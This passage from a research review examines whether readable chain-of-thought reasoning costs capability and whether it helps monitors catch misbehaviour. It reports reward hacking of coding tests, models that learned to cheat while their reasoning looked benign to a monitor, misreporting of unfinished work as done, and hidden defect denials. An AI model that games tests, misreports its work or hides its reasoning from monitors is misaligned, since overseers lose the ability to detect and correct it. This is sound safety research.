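*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* tested more languages, using puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. The researchers restricted the reasoning of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to particular scripts, but did not restrict the final answer. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions, accuracy was lowest when the models had to reason in the question's own script, and much higher when they had to use the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters. For Hindi, switching to the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115%.

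For English, French and Chinese questions, the models did about as well when restricted to the question's own script as with no restriction, and clearly worse when restricted to a different script. The Chinese result conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding on MATH500, though the models and problems differed. It also suggests that removing tokens does little harm when the model rarely needs them.

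The researchers also looked inside the models by converting the activity of intermediate layers into the tokens it would most likely produce. On Hindi questions, these tokens were mostly in Latin letters until the last few layers, where Hindi script appeared. The models may therefore have been doing something like translation whenever they reasoned in Hindi.

This loss of capability is real, but it comes from making the model reason in the user's language, which a safety team that works in English doesn't need. Developers could let a model reason in its strongest language and translate the reasoning for users.

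### The legibility tax

The prover-verifier game, in which a model learned to write solutions that a weaker model could check, led to a much larger loss of capability. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) began with a baseline model trained only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. Its solutions got longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

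This model came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the researchers had first fine-tuned it lightly on mathematical text that included human-written proofs. So this is another case in which a model lost a human style when it was rewarded for correct answers, and the damage was much worse than the language mixing in DeepSeek's small experiment.

The game kept the solutions readable enough that, by the end, contractors could check them about as well as the starting model's. The model also became much more accurate, but its accuracy stayed about 20 points below the baseline's, a gap called the legibility tax.

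Two features of the game probably account for part of the loss in capability. The same network had to play both the helpful prover and the "sneaky" one, so it spent much of its training learning to argue for wrong answers. Its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that sharing one network caused this. The reward also put persuasion ahead of correctness. Any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average earned −1, even if it was right. The researchers tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less smoothly.

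Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the model's reasoning from its proof, and Kim and Lee later almost eliminated the loss by doing something similar with a solver and a translator. During training, the translator lost reward for writing a convincing version of a wrong solution, a penalty that is possible only when the developer knows the right answer. Kim and Lee's version of the original game raised its starting model's accuracy from 9.6% to 22.3%, so the game slowed the model's improvement rather than reducing its ability.

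Reasoning models already separate their working from the final solution to some extent. DeepSeek-R1, for example, works through a problem at length and then writes a short, formal solution. Users may therefore get an answer they can check with very little loss of capability, but developers who want to read the working itself can't avoid the loss this way.

### Do demonstrations make models better?

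Demonstrations can also raise accuracy, particularly in smaller models. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned another on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The fine-tuned copy scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the other. It also did better at science and programming.

*Magistral* disputes the idea that small models gain little from reinforcement learning alone. Mistral's three versions of a 24-billion-parameter model scored as follows, in percent:

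| Benchmark | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5) | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

Reinforcement learning alone did about as well as demonstrations alone, and combining the two usually worked best. As in DeepSeek's results, demonstrations helped with programming, and the model trained without them scored higher on GPQA, though here by only 0.6 points.

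*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat demonstrations in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and at 32 billion. DeepSeek had found the reverse with the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The later researchers used a stronger reinforcement learning recipe, DAPO, and their benchmarks included grade-school math, which is much easier than AIME. DeepSeek's result may partly reflect how good its reinforcement learning was for models of that size.

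In DeepSeek's and Mistral's experiments, the demonstrations came from a larger and more capable model, so the smaller model could learn better methods from them regardless of their wording. The results show that good traces are valuable training data, but they don't show that a human style is what makes them valuable.

Demonstrations can also keep reinforcement learning from failing, especially when a model has to follow an unfamiliar procedure. In *InftyThink+*, where models alternate between reasoning and summarizing, accuracy rose fairly steadily during reinforcement learning if the model had first trained on demonstrations, but training collapsed without that step. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that examines images with tools and corrects itself. On CVBench, a visual benchmark, the model scored 75.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 83.8%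 when demonstrations came first.

A cold start can lower accuracy at first and still lead to a better model after reinforcement learning. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model to reason in code lowered its average score from 62.9% to 48.1%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score by 29.9 points. The researchers expected the initial drop because the demonstrations were meant to teach a format. Code is very different from DeepSeek's conversational style, so a temporary loss like this isn't necessarily caused by making reasoning sound human.

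More demonstrations are not always better. *SPEAR* (2026) varied how much of a dataset a model imitated before reinforcement learning, and got the best results with 30%. The researchers think that too much imitation leaves too little variety in a model's outputs for it to explore well. But they used the rest of the dataset for reinforcement learning, so each extra demonstration also left one fewer problem to practise on.

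Poor demonstrations can do lasting harm. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports that a video-understanding model scored about 3 to 7 points lower on three benchmarks when it imitated low-quality reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. The developers dropped the imitation stage.

### Which part of a demonstration helps?

Developers who rewrite reasoning traces in a human voice need to know whether they are changing what makes the traces useful. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies four helpful habits: checking results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the answer. A little fine-tuning on these habits let models that lacked them improve a great deal through reinforcement learning. Checking and backtracking mattered most, but the experiments used a number puzzle called Countdown, and the other two habits may matter more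 in other tasks.

*ASTER* (2026) gives a similar result for models that use tools. The researchers sorted 45,000 demonstrations by how many times each called a tool, then gave models trained on different groups the same reinforcement learning. Models that started from demonstrations with at least nine calls each did best on AIME 2025, and those that started from demonstrations with at most one call did worst. Demonstrations that teach a model to stop early can limit how well it performs after reinforcement learning.

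Wording seems to matter much less than structure. According to *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), models can learn to reason from traces with local mistakes, but the overall structure of trying, checking and revising has to stay coherent. Adding typical reasoning phrases to short solutions wasn't enough to teach models to reason.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, compared human and model reasoning as training data. They asked former math contest competitors to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in great detail. A Qwen2.5-32B model fine-tuned on these solutions solved 5.5% of a set of hard contest problems, compared with 19.3% when it was fine-tuned on QwQ-32B-Preview's traces for the same 50 problems.

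The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They added headings such as "But wait...", worked through simple cases first, and put the steps in the order someone might discover them. None of these versions beat the original. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers wrote too differently from one another for a model to learn a consistent pattern from so few examples. Length is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since both kinds of solution averaged about 3,000 tokens.

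Deleting the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from the model's traces hardly changed accuracy, which was 18.7% afterward. Traces that ended in a wrong answer worked just as well as those that ended in a correct one.

These are small experiments on one base model, but they are encouraging for DeepSeek's approach. If models learn mostly from the structure of a trace, an editor can probably change much of its wording with little loss of capability. Having people write the reasoning from scratch seems to sacrifice far more capability.

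Shortening the reasoning, however, may remove something the model needs. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* trained four small models on the texts from its reader study, then tested them on questions about which events overlapped in time. Training on DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, which readers had rated lowest, gave the best accuracy in three of the four models. The algorithm's traces, which readers had liked most, were the least effective for training. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* reports the same reversal, and also found that training on incorrect traces sometimes worked better than training on correct ones.

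The researchers conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance, and should generate separate explanations for people. That seems too strong for this experiment. The summaries of R1's traces had to be under 100 words, so they left out most of the reasoning steps as well as the clumsy style. A fairer test of style would compare raw traces with better-written versions of the same length and detail.

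### Does the cost depend on scale?

Model size affects some of these results. Guo and colleagues got no meaningful gains from reinforcement learning alone on early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their responses grew longer. Reinforcement learning alone did work on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion. Du and colleagues found that 20 traces were enough to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to reason, but even 50 weren't enough for models with 7 or 14 billion.

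However, the size cut-off isn't fixed, and what a model has already learned may matter as much as its size. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with reinforcement learning alone. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version.

The legibility tax was about 20 points for OpenAI's model and about 35 for Kim and Lee's much smaller one. Two experiments with different models and training methods can't establish a trend, but the difference could mean that the tax shrinks as models grow, perhaps because a more capable model can satisfy two goals at once.

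The gap in ability between a model and its reader may matter more than the model's size. Kirchner and colleagues found that their game worked when the verifier was trained with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's computation. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Solutions were also hard to read when the verifier had only 1/10,000 of the prover's training computation, and training became unstable. The researchers can't rule out poor training settings, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a much stronger model. People won't become better readers as models improve, so keeping reasoning readable for them could mean giving up more capability.

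DeepSeek's original worry also applies mainly to stronger models. Human-style reasoning would hold a model back most when the best method is one no person would use, and contest problems are a poor test of that because people have already solved them. DeepSeek-R1 is nearly two years old, and today's leading models are far more capable. A developer could test models of several sizes, find that readable reasoning barely reduces their performance, and then see the first clear loss on problems that nobody knows how to solve.

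## Does readable reasoning make a model easier to monitor?

Readable reasoning is worth some lost capability only if someone can use it. For safety, the main use is monitoring for bad behaviour. A model that reasons in ordinary English should be easier to monitor than one that writes "disclaim disclaim illusions", because a monitor has to understand the text to use it. But clear text can leave out what the monitor needs, and demonstrations chosen for readability don't necessarily teach a model to include it.

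### What monitors have caught

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. They watched what was then OpenAI's most advanced model as it trained on coding tasks that required it to pass a set of tests. The model found two general ways to avoid running the tests properly. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these hacks when it could read both the reasoning and the actions, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone. Its precision was similar in both cases (77% and 81%, respectively).

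The reasoning contained evidence that the monitor couldn't get from the actions. But the experiment didn't vary how readable the reasoning was, so it can't show how much a human style contributed.

Baker and colleagues write that a monitor can fail because the text lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't interpret it. If one monitor fails and another succeeds with the same text, the information was there and the problem was legibility. If every monitor fails, either problem could be the cause. A cold start that improves style helps with legibility, but it can't supply missing information.

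In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere published a position paper on monitoring. They give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans: it may need to write out its reasoning to succeed at a hard task, or it may do so only out of habit on an easier one. Reasoning written out of habit gives a monitor useful evidence but no guarantee. They warn that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the harmful part without writing it out.

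Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile and list four threats to it: more outcome-based reinforcement learning, rewards applied directly to the reasoning, indirect pressure from training on the final answers, and new model designs that reason without writing text. Demonstrations might slow the drift in wording that reinforcement learning allows, but they don't help with a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability throughout training and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls.

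A monitor can use a model's internal activity as well as its readable text. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that reasoned in text with models that reasoned in internal states, which are lists of numbers. They tested whether monitors could tell that a hint had changed a model's answer. The most consistent monitor was a classifier trained on the model's internal activity as it gave the answer. Monitors that read the text could match this classifier in mathematics, where the written working often failed to lead to the hinted answer. The text was less useful on common-sense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer. These models had only about a billion parameters and wrote very short reasoning, so the comparison may not hold for large reasoning models.

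### Clear reasoning that leaves out the cause

Demonstrations teach a model what reasoning should look like. DeepSeek warned that its first-person style might win unwarranted trust. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which 10 demonstrations with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning performance. If models can learn the form of reasoning from examples with faulty content, they could also learn to write clearly without learning to report what decided their answers. This remains an inference, because the experiment measured performance rather than the accuracy of such reports.

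Plenty of direct evidence shows that fluent reasoning can be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes older models that favoured an answer because of how the researchers had arranged the options, then argued for it in detail without mentioning the arrangement. It also describes models that make a mistake in their written steps but still reach the right answer, apparently by correcting the mistake internally.

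Newer models do this too. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) collects published examples. On one contest problem, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The real sum is 60,671, but 237 was the correct answer to the problem, and Anthropic suspects the model had memorised it. Other examples come from coding tasks that were impossible because the necessary tools were missing. In its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol often considered explaining this, but its final response could present unverified work as finished. The older GPT-5.5 more often wrote that it would proceed as though it had made the changes, which would have alerted a monitor.

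These failures also occur without planted hints, though the hints make them easier to study. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered "Yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer.

A monitor can miss a problem even when the reasoning states its motive openly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stuck to a source when the task required it. In 65% of Claude's traces on one set of sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. This would look responsible to a monitor that hadn't seen the original instruction. The remedy here is to give the monitor more context, since it could probably catch the failure if it saw that instruction.

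### Three ways to shape reasoning

People often treat several kinds of training as one when they discuss "training on the chain of thought". Developers can fine-tune a model on reasoning before reinforcement learning, fine-tune it on reasoning afterwards, or reward the reasoning itself. Each method can select for style or for content:

| Intervention | Selecting for style | Selecting for content |
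|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Edited traces in a conversational first person | Traces whose steps support the answer |
| Fine-tuning afterwards | Traces filtered for mixed languages and long paragraphs | Traces that state how a hint affected the answer |
| Rewarding the reasoning | A bonus for keeping to one language | A penalty for alarming a monitor, or a bonus for admitting the use of a hint |

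Very little is known about how a cold start, or fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, affects monitorability. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, demonstrations with explicit thinking made later reasoning more "faithful", but the paper uses that word for steps that logically support the answer. A model could meet that standard and still conceal that it got the answer from a hint. Baker and colleagues call the effect of fine-tuning on monitorability unclear, and note that fine-tuning could introduce reasoning that is harder to monitor, which reinforcement learning might then strengthen.

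*Learning to Be Monitored* describes a way to train models to disclose how they used, or rejected, extra information in a prompt. The researchers instructed a copy of each model to explain this, removed unclear explanations, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest without showing it the instructions. Monitorability rose by 2 to 19 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the monitor.

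Part of such a gain can be misleading, because a model may give the hinted answer when it would have given the same answer anyway. A monitor that says "the hint caused this" is then wrong, but the usual score can't always tell. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer at a rate $p_1$ with the hint and $p_0$ without it, and the monitor flags a share $T$ of the hinted answers. The share of answers really caused by the hint that the monitor catches, $r_c$, must satisfy

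$$\frac{T+R-1}{R} \le r_c \le \frac{T}{R}, \qquad R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. If the hint raises the rate from 40% to 80% and the monitor flags 60% of those answers, $r_c$ could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The researchers therefore scored their models with both limits. Using the lower one, fine-tuning still gained about 4 to 14 points. That is encouraging, but they didn't test whether the gains survive when a model has been told to conceal its reasons.

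Fine-tuning at this stage can also go badly, as it may have done in o3's safety training.

Baker and colleagues also trained a less advanced model that earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged no cheating in its reasoning. Early in training, the model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated no more than before. Later it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning read like a sensible plan for fixing the code, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. This is some of the clearest evidence that readable reasoning alone doesn't make a model monitorable.

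Rewarding a model for admitting what it did can make it easier to monitor. The reward in *Learning to Be Monitored* was 4 points when a model did what the added prompt text encouraged and said so in its reasoning, -2 when its reasoning and behaviour disagreed, and 0 when it neither followed the text nor said it had. Monitorability scores rose for every combination of model and monitor, by amounts ranging from less than 1 point to about 30. But some of the added prompts encouraged deception, so a model that openly explained its deception earned more than one that stayed honest. A developer who used this reward would need to check that the model hadn't also become more willing to deceive.

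Anwar and colleagues avoided using a monitor at all. They rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output that followed:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{n\,p(o_i \mid z_i)}{p(o_i \mid z_1)+\dots+p(o_i \mid z_n)}$$

Here the model makes $n$ attempts at a prompt. Attempt $i$ has reasoning $z_i$ and an output $o_i$ of $L_i$ tokens, and $p(o_i \mid z)$ is the probability the model assigns to that output given the prompt and reasoning $z$. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. Reasoning such as "I'll think carefully and then reply" would fit every output equally and earn about zero. A model could also earn this reward by reasoning in a private code, so the researchers added a penalty for changing what the model outputs after a given piece of reasoning.

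The researchers tested the new training on a customer support model that had learned to hide product defects. Before the training, the model denied defects in 56% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 40% of the denials. Afterwards, it denied them in 25%, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. The researchers had deliberately created this problem in the model, and they acknowledge that the method still needs testing on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

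Other rewards have had mixed results. *FaithRL* (2026) raised the share of reasoning steps that an automated judge considered faithful from 51% to 83%, while ordinary outcome rewards made no meaningful difference. But the judge compared each step with a correct solution, so the score is closer to a measure of correctness than of faithfulness. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that rewards for accuracy often made vision-language models less faithful. Adding a reward for faithfulness kept the models' reasoning consistent with their answers, but training could collapse onto shortcuts.

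Rewarding a model for short reasoning doesn't select for clarity or disclosure. When Anwar and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, average coverage on science questions (whether the text contains all the necessary reasoning) fell from 3.67 to 3.24 out of 4. Legibility fell less, by about 0.2 judging from their combined scores. Less coverage doesn't always make a model harder to monitor, though. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that shortening reasoning mostly reduced faithfulness but largely preserved monitorability.

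### When outcome rewards help

Training with ordinary outcome rewards can make a model easier to monitor, even though those rewards don't depend on its reasoning. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong and colleagues trained two small models and found that the gain depended heavily on the training data. In most of their tests, they planted a hint in a question and checked whether a monitor could detect its influence.

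Instruction-following data, in which prompts place explicit constraints on the response, produced the largest early gain in monitorability, 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Science data raised it by only 0.06 and made one of the models harder to monitor on code. The researchers also trained models on mathematics, code and science and then on instruction-following alone. For Qwen3-4B, the best monitorability score was 0.64 with this extra stage and 0.54 without it. For the smaller model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 0.57 and 0.42. The extra stage also added training, but the choice of data probably mattered, since gains from other kinds of training tended to level off.

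Models that performed better were not reliably easier to monitor. Accuracy rose in most runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and changed sign between models and subjects. Training the smaller model only on instruction-following made it easier to monitor but noticeably worse at its tasks.

Xiong and colleagues also examined the models' attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. Models that were easier to monitor attended more to the prompt, and their answers tended to attend less to the reasoning. Because the hints were in the prompt, a model might mention them more often without relying any more on its written reasoning. The researchers warn that this could give a false sense of monitorability.

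The smaller model's average score was also lower when training allowed longer responses or used harder problems, which is discouraging for anyone training a large reasoning model. The score was 0.36 with a response limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. Training on easy problems gave 0.39, compared with 0.21 for hard ones.

### Can models control what they write?

Monitoring would be much less reliable if a model could reshape its reasoning at will. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether models can do this by giving them instructions about their reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. The 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were not following the instruction, but still failed to follow it.

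Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning reduced that control. Reinforcement learning (RL) also reduced it in OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a model trained by RL alone, whose score fell more than tenfold. The training method that people blame for unreadable text therefore made this model less able to manipulate its reasoning on request. However, writing in lowercase is very different from hiding a plan, and OpenAI describes these tasks as proxies that could give too high or too low an estimate.

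By November, Pachocki and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. They also found that base models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. They expect both changes to make future models harder to monitor. Most demonstrations are model-generated, so the data that make reasoning readable could also make it easier for the model to control.

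A readable style can't help a monitor with reasoning that the model never writes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

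### When the monitor has the text and still fails

Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. In November 2026, they published two case studies of visible reasoning. In one, open models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury could see the code, the open model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer.

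For the main model, the jury agreed with human labels on 42% of 59 unseen cases, while always guessing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It unanimously accepted one of the others, in which null characters hidden in a string were supposed to cause a memory overflow. This was impossible because every function involved stops reading at the first null character.

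The monitor could see the text and had a reference answer, so hidden reasoning doesn't explain the failure. Two human annotators with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests that the jury lacked the expertise or applied it badly. The strongest juror was GPT-5.4, which is well behind today's best models, so a newer monitor might do better. Clearer prose from the model under review probably wouldn't have helped much.

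In the other study, the researchers added a hint from a supposed authority to factual questions. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed in a small set of cases, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer, so the monitor's success is not evidence that reading the reasoning helped. Baker and colleagues tested this more convincingly by comparing the same monitor with and without access to the chain of thought.
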